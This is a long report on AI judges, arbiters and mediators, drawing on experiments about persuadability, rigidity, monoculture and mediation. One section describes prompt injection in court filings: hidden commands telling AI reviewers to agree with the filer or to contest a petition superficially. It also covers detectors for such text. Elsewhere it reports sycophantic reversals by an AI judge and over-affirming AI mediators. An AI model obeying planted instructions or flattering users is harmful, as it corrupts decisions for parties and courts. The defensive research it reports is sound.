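The 61 federal judges who took the original test reached the designers' answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and older models did worse. GPT-5's runs were 25 repeats of each of eight versions of one dispute, so they are much better evidence that it answers consistently than that it would handle other areas of law well.

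GPT-4.1, one of the older models, was consistent without being reliably correct. It always applied South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule, and it was right in exactly half the runs. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have been applying the law of the friends' home state, whatever the governing doctrine was.

### Were the judges wrong?

The judges' departures from the law tended to favour plaintiffs. The law called for the Kansas cap in 46% of the cases they decided, but they applied it in 31%. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2023) reports some bias in favour of plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard, but none in favour of the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran think the judges may have considered it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation.

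They also doubt that all the departures were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and its courts have left some room for exceptions. A judge who gave the accident's location more weight may have been using discretion the law allows. Posner and Saran's results for each version support this. When every version is weighted equally, the judges reached the designers' answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and only 45% under South Dakota's standard. Most of the gap between the judges and GPT-5 therefore comes from cases where the "correct" answer is most open to argument.

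That still leaves the Wyoming cases, where the rule is clear. Some judges may have misapplied it because they had only 50 minutes and no clerks. About eight judges saw each version, so the percentages are rough.

Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote an earlier version of *Judge AI* in which Posner and Saran argue that judges' "apparent weakness" is "actually a strength" because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. In that version, Posner and Saran also reason that GPT-4o decided like students, so it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

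The second argument is weak because judges can be better than students overall and still have some bad habits. Experienced judges may be better at managing a trial or weighing testimony, but worse at ignoring a defendant's nationality. Posner and Saran are more cautious in their later work, which leaves open whether models that follow the law more faithfully are becoming better or worse judges.

### Law or justice, depending on the instructions

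Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same tension on a much larger scale, using cases in which a legal rule conflicted with the fair result in the circumstances. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions.

In Katz and Zamir's study, people balanced law and justice, but the models hardly did. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. Their decisions also showed far less random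 variation than people's.

Suppose the bakery's contract requires the owner to report defects in writing within 30 days, and the owner reports the leak on day 31 after a week in hospital. Some human arbitrators would reject the complaint, some would excuse the delay, and some would seek a compromise, such as a smaller deduction for the leak. An AI arbiter that behaved like these models would treat all late owners alike, enforcing the deadline if its instructions mentioned the law and ignoring it if they mentioned justice.

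This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the instructions. Parties to an arbitration can already agree that the arbitrator should decide by fairness instead of strict law, though few do. With an AI arbiter, they might have to choose between one that never excuses a day's delay and one that doesn't take deadlines seriously. The models Katz and Zamir tested are no longer the newest, but GPT-5's perfect score suggests that later models didn't become more flexible when told to apply the law.

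Telling an arbiter to follow the law also helps little when the law doesn't settle the case. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes three such situations: new facts that the law didn't anticipate, standards such as "workmanlike" that are too imprecise to show whether a case meets them, and values that have no common scale. Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that a judge in these cases has to engage with values that people dispute and keep renegotiating, so the decision can't be reduced to computation.

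An arbiter that always reads "workmanlike" strictly takes a side in such a dispute, even if its procedure looks neutral. In *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), the philosopher Dasha Pruss and the lawyer Jessie Allen make a related objection to judges who ask language models what a law's words ordinarily mean. They argue that this replaces the judge's decision about what the law is with a prediction of many people's subjective judgements, including their biases.

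### What discretion costs unpopular parties

Discretion is more attractive when it helps an owner in hospital than when it hurts a defendant who gets less sympathy. The unrepentant Serb faced the same charge under the same law as the remorseful Croat, but had a worse chance because the judges sympathised with the Croat. People who expect judges to dislike them have good reason to want a decision-maker that considers only the rule and the relevant facts.

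The bias would also have been hard to prove. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character and instead discussed policy and precedent, although the precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions. An appeal court reading those reasons would have found nothing to object to.

Compassion for one side can also hurt the other. In the car accident, avoiding the cap gives the injured passenger an extra $500,000, but the friend who was driving would have to pay roughly half of the full $750,000 personally. If the bakery's arbitrator excuses the owner's late notice, the builder loses the protection of a deadline both parties agreed to, and perhaps the chance to inspect the roof before the evidence changed.

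None of this answers the complaint that some rules are bad, but it does mean a fair comparison should count the people discretion harms as well as those it helps. A good system might follow rules strictly by default and allow exceptions on grounds stated in advance, such as illness, so that an unpopular owner in hospital gets the same extension as a charming one. Parties could write those exceptions into their contract, but only for problems they can foresee.

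### One decision-maker everywhere

An arbiter used by one institution affects only the people who go there. If many institutions adopt the same model, it can repeat the same mistake about a person at each one.

Suppose a builder who keeps poor records has five disputes, each at a different institution. If arbitrators wrongly reject 20% of such builders' claims, independently of one another, the chance that one builder wrongly loses all five is about 0.03% (0.2^5). Now suppose all five institutions use the same model, and it always misreads the kind of records that a fifth of these builders keep. The average error rate is still 20%, but all the errors now fall on that fifth, who wrongly lose every dispute even if they go to a different institution.

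Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many institutions relying on the same decision-making system, or on systems built from shared data or models. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer may not seriously wrong anyone, but that the same arbitrary rule across a whole market can shut a person out of much of it. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that separate systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same individuals. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, so institutions that buy from one company won't necessarily concentrate bad outcomes in this way.

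Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses a mathematical model to show that two firms can end up with worse employees in total if both switch to the same, more accurate hiring algorithm than if each uses its own less accurate judgement. When the firms evaluate candidates independently, the second may notice a good candidate whom the first missed. Only one arbiter normally hears each dispute, so the result doesn't carry over directly to arbitration, but it does apply when a decision is reviewed. If the same model reviews its own decision, it is likely to miss whatever it missed the first time, and even models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

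A single decision-maker also removes disagreement that can improve the law. In 2019, after the judges had taken Klerman and Spamann's test, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the Kansas cap for interfering with the constitutional right to a jury trial. Posner and Saran count 14 state supreme courts that have rejected similar caps. Unlike those courts, the judges in the experiment weren't free to review the cap itself, but the experiment suggests that unease about caps is widespread among judges. If one model decided every case, never resisting a rule and always reading a standard the same way, fewer disagreements would reach a higher court.

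The loss is smaller for arbitration, since most awards are confidential and don't bind later arbitrators. A few human judges at the top of the court system might also be enough to develop the law while a model handled small claims. But those judges would need some way to learn about the problem cases. If disputes over leaking roofs all go to one private arbiter, courts will see fewer of them, and the arbiter's reading of "workmanlike" could become the building trade's working standard without any court having chosen it. Rizner describes choosing a model, at scale, as choosing among competing philosophies of contract.

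*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that Posner made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture. When a case could go either way, he would rather have a human "flip the coin" than a language model, because people can then argue about the result. That isn't much comfort to the losing party, but people can argue with a judge, appoint different judges and persuade the next one. Whether they can do the same with a model depends on who controls it.

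### Feeling heard

Even an unbiased arbiter might seem unfair to the people it judges. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, describes two experiments in which ordinary people read about legal proceedings and rated their fairness. Participants rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. The gap seemed to depend largely on how accurate and thorough people expected each judge to be, and those expectations could change with the evidence.

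Whether people accept AI also depends on what it does. In a nationally representative survey in Kenya, people considered it no less legitimate for judges to rely on computer-generated legal research than on a human assistant's, but research is a much smaller role than deciding the case. Neither result shows how real losing parties would feel, because people who read about a stranger's dispute may react differently from an owner who has just lost $40,000 in a machine's ruling.

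A hearing can change the decision as well as make the parties feel heard. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats each side's opportunity to be heard, and to contest the other side's evidence, as fundamental to a fair trial. Judge Norton says that new judges learn how to make parties feel heard, but also that she has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. The American Arbitration Association's practice of letting the parties correct the AI's summaries could help the builder feel heard and also inform the arbiter about the extractor fan.

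It is harder to say whether a model can offer everything people want from a judge. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) presents an ideal of judging, based on the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that requires some inherently human virtues as well as legal knowledge. A party who shares that ideal might reject an AI arbiter even if its awards were as good as a human's. Another party might care only about getting the money quickly. Arbitration could accommodate both, as long as neither has to accept the other's choice.

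### Being trusted and deserving trust

A vendor can increase trust in an arbiter without improving its decisions. The AI arbiter that underpays everyone by $8,000 could hold a patient hearing, summarise each side's case accurately and write clear reasons. Each claimant would see only one award and couldn't tell from it that all the others were too low as well. Human arbitrators who are right on average might get worse ratings, because some of their awards would look strange.

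Written reasons are a particularly uncertain guide to whether a decision is fair. Posner warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, so a persuasive opinion doesn't prove that the decision was fair. The judges in the war crimes experiment had the same problem, so this isn't a reason to prefer humans. An expert panel like the one Volokh proposes could detect bad reasoning in a single case, but it could find every one of the underpaying arbiter's awards reasonable if it read them one at a time.

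People may also make the opposite mistake and distrust an arbiter that treats them better than human arbitrators would. An unpopular party, for example, could lose that benefit by insisting on a human judge.

An institution should therefore measure whether parties feel fairly treated separately from whether the awards are fair. It can ask parties whether they felt heard, and report winners' and losers' answers separately, since people tend to like procedures that they won. To find out whether the arbiter deserves their trust, it needs audits of the awards that show the average error for claimants, for respondents, and for groups such as builders without lawyers. If a new hearing stage raised satisfaction from 60% to 80% but claimants still received $8,000 too little, the institution would have improved the parties' experience without making the awards fairer.

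## How parties adapt to an arbiter whose habits are known

An AI arbiter that applies one standard to every dispute gives people a reason to learn that standard. A builder and a bakery owner in a dispute could read the arbiter's past awards, or run its model themselves, to predict how it would rule.

Parties who can run their case through the arbiter's model beforehand can end a dispute early. Suppose a builder claims $40,000 from an owner and expects an 80% chance of winning, while the owner puts the builder's chance at 50%. If fighting costs them $8,000 more in total than settling, Priest and Klein's model predicts that they will fight. Now suppose both run the full file through the arbiter's model 100 times, and the builder wins 70 times. Their estimates should now be close, and settling near $28,000 would save them both money. But that figure reflects what the model would probably do,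 which may differ from what the builder deserves. If the model favours owners, so will the settlements, and an audit of awards won't include those cases.

A party that knows an arbiter's habits can use them to win a case it ought to lose. If past awards show that the arbiter gives weight to roofers' reports with dated photographs, a careful builder will take more photographs, but a careless one might make a thin report look thorough. How well this works depends on how easily presentation sways the arbiter.

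### Twenty AI judges and four advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an AI judge's decision depends on who argues the case. They point out that a judge has to be open to persuasion, or a hearing is pointless, but shouldn't simply side with the better advocate.

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which the real judges had split. Five came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's American collection, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. In each trial, two different advocates argued opposite sides of a randomly chosen case, and an AI judge read the facts and both arguments and named the winner. They tested 20 judge configurations, some of which used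 the same model with different amounts of reasoning, in about 24,000 trials.

Chance determined which side each advocate argued. If a judge ignored the arguments, any two advocates would therefore each win about half of their trials against each other. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability by a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins.

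Every judge was persuadable to some extent. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The strongest was usually GPT-5.1 and the weakest GPT-4o, which is about 18 months older. The table shows five of the judges. (For the last two columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had withdrawn.)

| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Switched after hearing only the other side | Switched when the order was reversed |
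|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 58% |

Each judge saw each pair of advocates only about 100 times in each version of the experiment, so the gap between 72% and 73% could easily be chance. The cases are also hard by design, and a good advocate presumably has much less influence on a dispute with a clear answer.

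### Independent judges and confused ones

A judge may resist good advocates because it has formed a sound view of its own, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one, in which case the better advocate has no advantage. GPT-5 nano looks like the most independent judge by the first column alone, but that column does not distinguish between these two explanations.

To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases on the facts alone, then decide them again with an unanswered argument for the opposite side. Gemini changed its decision 7% of the time, so it seems to have formed a stable judgement from the facts. GPT-5 nano changed its decision 82% of the time. It apparently accepted almost any argument when it saw only one, and had trouble choosing between two.

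Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments also led GPT-5 nano to name a different winner in 58% of trials, more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. An institution that chose its arbiter for low persuadability could therefore end up with the worst of the twenty judges.

In the one-sided test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument. The figure rose to 55% when the request also included its own earlier decision, with the argument as a reply to it. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models learn when developers train them to be helpful. In an automated review like the one in Forethought's design, a model with this tendency might overturn many sound decisions if only the loser argued, so the winner should always get a chance to reply.

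### Substance and style

Suttle and Lillis found signs that stronger advocates win partly by finding better legal points, which may improve the decisions, and partly by writing more smoothly, which probably doesn't.

Two copies of the same advocate argued against each other, and only one had a summary of the arguments that real lawyers had made in the case. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so legal substance made some difference. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their rankings are only a rough guide. Even so, the AI judges seem to have responded partly to something that these readers didn't value.

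The experiment included no human judges, so it can't show whether AI judges are easier to sway than people. Human judges presumably respond to good lawyers too, which is why clients pay a lot for them. Suttle and Lillis don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. The large models they tested are now about a year old.

### Rehearsing before filing

A party that can run the arbiter's model, or a similar one, can write several versions of its submission, test them on that model, and file the one that does best. It can do this without understanding what persuades the arbiter.

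Suppose the builder has an AI system write 20 versions of the same case without changing the facts. The versions' chances of winning average 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Rehearsing each version 100 times at 57 cents a run costs $1,140. The version that wins most often would have a true chance of about 67% on average, though it would win about 71% of its rehearsals because the top result usually owes something to luck. If the winning party gets the whole $40,000, the extra 17 percentage points are worth about $6,700 to the builder. In a clear case, the versions' chances would differ much less, so rehearsal would gain the builder little.

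Parties can also learn a model's general tendencies. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, the advocate who made more separate points won 59% of the time before one small Qwen model but only 43–45% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro. The advocates differed in other ways, so the number of points may not be the cause. A party with access to the model could test this by adding and removing points.

Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, two lawyers at Reed Smith, expect this kind of preparation. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), they imagine parties testing their arguments on "shadow" models that imitate the American Arbitration Association's system. An imitation would be less reliable than the original, since outsiders don't have the association's training data or see its drafts. Hall's proposal for prediction markets would make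 rehearsal much easier, because it calls for publishing the exact model and instructions in advance.

Full determinism would make this tactic even easier. If the builder knows the random seed and has every other document, it needs only one winning draft. It would have those documents, because under the association's rules the claimant files the last reply. Suppose each harmless rewording has a 5% chance of changing the result in the builder's favour. With 20 rewordings, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). An institution can block this tactic by keeping the seed secret until the last document has arrived. It could also decide each case over several runs, with both sides' arguments restated in neutral language, so that no single choice of words has much effect on the result.

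### Cheap advocates on both sides

Lawyers have long studied judges, but rehearsing against an AI arbiter's model is more precise because a party can test many drafts and file the best. A lawyer who has appeared before the same human arbitrator for twenty years may know that she dislikes long submissions and wants to see the invoices first, but can't try 20 drafts on her. She might also notice that someone is playing to her tastes, and the lawyer in her next case may never have met her. Rehearsing against a model also costs far less than hiring the experienced lawyer.

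The low cost could help the weaker side. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says that chatbots may be the only source of advice for some people without lawyers, though they can rarely check it. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that the choice of chatbot could matter a great deal. Judges usually split most evenly between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were similarly persuasive. An owner with a current model might therefore argue nearly as well as a company with a different current model, but an owner with an old one would be at a serious disadvantage.

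Smiley and Rogers worry that the parties with the most sophisticated tools will gain an advantage. Companies also benefit from scale. A customer with a $60 complaint won't spend $1,140 on rehearsals, but a company facing 10,000 similar complaints can perfect one standard reply for about 11 cents a case. The company may also have chosen the model that arbitrates.

Keeping the model secret wouldn't remove this advantage, because a company with 1,000 past awards can work out the arbiter's habits anyway. The institution could make this fairer by offering both sides the same rehearsal tool, or at least a list of the points that usually matter in such disputes. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the summary of real lawyers' arguments helped the weaker advocate more. GPT-4o with the summary beat GPT-4o without it in about 61% of trials, compared with about 54% for GPT-5.1.

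### Hidden instructions in filings

Some parties put instructions to the model in their documents instead of trying to persuade it, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the parties' documents as one stream of text, and can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. In court filings, the injected text is usually white on a white page, so software reads it but people don't see it.

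Brazil has had the most publicised cases. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas punished two lawyers for hiding a command in a petition, a ruling that Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, describes as the country's first public precedent of this kind. The command told any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the lawyers may have been targeting the other side's AI. The court's own tool, which helps judges draft rulings, detected the command. The court fined the lawyers about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. By November, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, as Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças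 processuais*.

In July 2026, a man representing himself in Connecticut hid instructions in a motion telling any AI model that reviewed it to agree with him. When the judge ordered him to explain, he hid more text in his reply. He said he had been auditing the court's AI, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). The judge took away his right to file electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that this is believed to be the first such sanction in an American court.

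All of these people got caught, so their cases don't show how often hidden text works. Experiments suggest that it usually works on a system with no defences. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden instructions succeeded 98.6% of the time across different models. A review of 128 studies from 2022 to 2025 found success rates above 90% against unprotected systems and no definitive solution, according to Melo & Alcântara Sociedade de Advogados' *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026).

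### Catching planted text

One defence compares what a person sees on the page with what the model reads. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector that does this, and *CrackedPDFs* (2026) treats the mismatch as the core of the problem. An institution could also convert each page to an image and give the arbiter only the text visible in it. Neither method would stop an instruction in ordinary black type, such as a clause telling automated reviewers to treat the builder's certificate as conclusive.

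Software can look for such instructions directly, but this is difficult because legal documents are full of commands. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) planted instructions in commercial contracts, tested 11 specialised filters and judged none of them usable. Some filters flagged nearly every clean contract, while others flagged almost nothing, even when contracts contained planted instructions.

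General language models did far better. Heimann and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to consider whom an instruction addressed and what effect it would have. It flagged none of 1,193 clean contracts and reliably told altered contracts from the originals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the contracts and Opus checked only what Haiku flagged, the two caught 90% of the planted instructions in one collection without a false alarm, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. The researchers work for Ivo, which sells contract-review software.

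They measured whether a model detects planted text, not whether the text would have changed its answer. Their attacks also came from a fixed set, whereas a real party could practise against the detector as well, rewording the instruction until the detector missed it.

Penalties can make up for some of what detectors miss. Suppose a detector catches 90% of planted instructions, and half of the rest change the result. A builder who plants one in a hopeless $40,000 claim gains $2,000 on average (5% of $40,000). If the penalty for getting caught is $16,000, as in Parauapebas, the expected penalty is $14,400. But a Brazilian Supreme Court justice fined another lawyer only 5,000 reais (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*), and a small fine deters few people if the claim is large. An arbitration institution could write a heavier penalty into its rules, such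 as dismissal of the claim.

### False evidence

A forged document may contain nothing that these detectors look for. The UK Judiciary warns judges that people now use AI to make fake text, images and video, though it notes that courts have always had to deal with forgeries. The owner could generate a photograph of a flooded storeroom, or the builder could generate an email in which the owner approves the roof.

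Human arbitrators can fall for these too, but an AI arbiter in a documents-only case has fewer ways to check, since it can't question the roofer or look at the ceiling. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, lawyers at McDermott Will & Emery who contributed to the same commentary as Smiley and Rogers, doubt that an AI arbiter can decide how much weight to give contradictory or unreliable documents.

A party willing to forge evidence can also use the arbiter's public record to decide what to forge. If the arbiter has sided with the party who produced a dated photograph in most of its disputes about roofs, a dated photograph is the obvious thing to fake. The same trick could then work in every similar case, whereas some human arbitrators hearing those cases would probably be suspicious.

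The bakery's owner is fairly safe from a false photograph of the roof, because the roof is still there and a third roofer can inspect it. A false email about a past conversation is harder to disprove. An institution could ask for original files instead of copies, require signed statements from the people who made the files, and move a case to a human arbitrator with a hearing when one side alleges forgery. The last rule needs a limit, since a party who expected to lose before the AI could allege forgery to avoid its ruling.

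### When a good record goes out of date

Adaptation can make a track record misleading even if nobody changes the model or its configuration. Suppose an arbiter gets 2% of cases wrong when the parties write ordinary submissions, but 10% wrong when one side has rehearsed. Auditors check its first 1,000 awards, all made before anyone rehearsed, and find about 20 errors. Two years later, one side has rehearsed in half of the cases. The error rate is now 6% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%), three times the rate the auditors found.

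Evidence can lose its value even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose 100 builders have disputes over roofs, and 70 of the roofs are sound. At first only 30 builders ask customers to sign a completion certificate, and 27 of those 30 did sound work. An arbiter that learns to favour builders with certificates will be right in 90% of those cases. Once the awards are public, every builder has customers sign a certificate at handover. If the quality of the work stays the same, an arbiter that still trusts certificates will be right only 70% of the time.

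Human arbitrators face the same change, but they may notice that everybody now has a certificate and start to discount it. A frozen configuration that processes one file at a time can't detect this. Freezing the version protects parties from an unexpected change of standard, but it also gives them a fixed standard to adapt to. A new version could correct the problem, though it would need a new track record.

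An institution can measure part of the damage in advance with Suttle and Lillis's method. It could take 300 disputes that experts have already checked, keep the facts and evidence fixed, and have a strong model argue for the builder and a weak one for the owner. It would then swap the two models and count how many awards changed. That count would be more useful to a party deciding how far to trust the arbiter's record if the institution repeated the test every year with the newest models, since the other side will be using those.

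## AI mediators: private information and voluntary agreement

A mediator can't impose an agreement, so a builder who thinks an AI mediator has misread the bakery's contract can reject its proposal and go to arbitration.

That protection is weaker than it sounds, because the mediator influences what the parties think of the proposal. It may learn in private that the builder can't pay a supplier next month, and it chooses which options to mention. It can tell the builder that the claim looks risky, and the builder won't know whether it told the owner the same about the defence. A mediator does much of its work in private conversations with one side, whereas an arbiter in a documents-only case works from a file that both sides have read.

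The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution list the parties' self-determination first in their *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), ahead of impartiality and confidentiality. Under these standards, a mediator must not undermine it to get a higher settlement rate.

### Why a high settlement rate proves little

A settlement rate is easy to measure, but a mediator can raise it by pressuring the parties. Suppose one mediator settles 80 of 100 disputes, and 24 of those settlements end up back in court within a year. A gentler mediator settles 65 of 100, and six end up back in court. The gentler mediator has the lower settlement rate but produced more agreements that lasted the year (59 against 56).

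Researchers have mostly counted settlements. The Supreme Court of Ohio (2018) published a summary of 47 studies of what mediators do. Among the studies of mediators who offer opinions or recommendations, 25 measured settlement and related outcomes, but only nine measured the parties' perceptions or relationships.

For the Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), researchers observed real sessions, questioned the parties and checked which cases later returned to court. According to the Maryland Judiciary's summary, cases were more likely to return if the mediator had spent a larger share of the time with each side separately, and less likely if the mediator had drawn out the parties' own ideas. *What works in alternative dispute resolution?*, a journal article on small claims, reports that mediators who offered their own solutions had worse long-term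 results. In custody cases, the Maryland Judiciary found that parents with more directive mediators filed more adversarial motions over the next twelve months.

These findings are correlations. A mediator may separate two people because they are already shouting, and people who shout may be more likely to end up in court anyway. But the findings are still a concern for AI mediators, which tend to suggest many solutions.

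### A dispute over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared disputes with an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator. They recruited 164 Americans online to play a seller whose buyer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed it was the wrong one and wanted a refund. The buyer and seller had also posted negative reviews of each other. GPT-4o played every buyer, so that the disputes would get heated enough to need a mediator. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points by importance among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies, and could earn up to $3 extra for a deal that matched those priorities.

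Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had another online recruit as mediator, and 59 had no mediator. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote to the parties. The human mediators worked from nearly the same instructions.

Talks collapsed in 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53). The AI did about 11 percentage points better than the human mediators, with a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true difference could range from the AI being 30 points better to 8 points worse. A study would need roughly 340 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 11 points.

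The effect on the sellers' mood was clearer. GPT-4.1 scored how much anger, fear and sadness the sellers expressed, from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after, a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations. People may calm down on their own after an outburst, so Hale and Gratch also had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have stepped in during the unmediated disputes. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly at those points, or after the human mediators' messages. The scores are rough, though, because GPT-4.1's ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness or fear.

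The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, and the human mediators did so at 7% of theirs. This may have helped when the two sides cared about different things. For each standard deviation of extra scope for trade-offs, the seller's score rose by 0.39 standard deviations more with the AI than with a human (p = 0.04). The joint score, half of which came from a buyer who wasn't a real person, rose by 0.37 standard deviations more, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Disputes that ended without a deal scored zero, so part of the AI's advantage may come from reaching a deal more often.

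Hale and Gratch acknowledge that results with an AI buyer may not carry over to two angry people, and that trained mediators would be a harder comparison than novices. The task also differs from real mediation because both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, whereas a real mediator has to get people to reveal their priorities.

### Preparing students for a roommate dispute

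Mediators can learn those priorities in pre-mediation, when they talk to each side alone before the parties meet, but many skip it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of mediators had no substantive conversation beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

Bergen and Kraus asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared for 8–10 minutes with a system built on GPT-4o, and 18 with a professional human mediator. On a five-point scale, average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by 0.80 with the AI and 0.73 with a human. The AI also guessed the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 versus 0.95 for the human mediators.

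But the AI agreed with students too much. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of messages from humans. Students who talked to the AI rated the three issues as slightly more important afterwards (+0.20), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (−0.36). If a mediator makes both sides more stubborn, it is harder for them to reach an agreement, even if they are happier.

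In a follow-up with 22 other students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to challenge vague answers and test unrealistic hopes. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust rose by only 0.41 this time, which wasn't statistically significant, so people may trust a mediator less if it pushes back. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the students' positions still hardened in the follow-up.

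The participants were small groups of students who described their own feelings minutes after a conversation about invented roommates. No negotiation followed, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of preparation would have led to a better agreement. The system was also instructed not to mention in its introduction that it was an AI, though it had to admit this if asked. The trust scores may therefore be a poor guide to how people would feel about a mediator they knew was an AI.

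### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is older and concerned politics. It tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. The system collects a written opinion from each member of a small group on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model then drafts a batch of possible group statements (32, for instance), and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners. Members vote and write critiques, and the system revises the statement.

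*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports results from 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after mediated discussions, but not after unmediated ones. The AI's statements were no better than the human mediators' at including the minority's position. After members sent in critiques, the system gave minority views more weight than their share of the group warranted.

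Some critics object to making agreement the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, so a machine built to maximise agreement may work against the kind of discussion he valued. Other critics object to the format. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants can't talk to each other directly, and Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate.

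Later researchers have tried to fix specific weaknesses. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that minorities influenced the statements only on average, and looks for a voting rule that would guarantee them influence every time. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to reduce the time they spend reading and writing.

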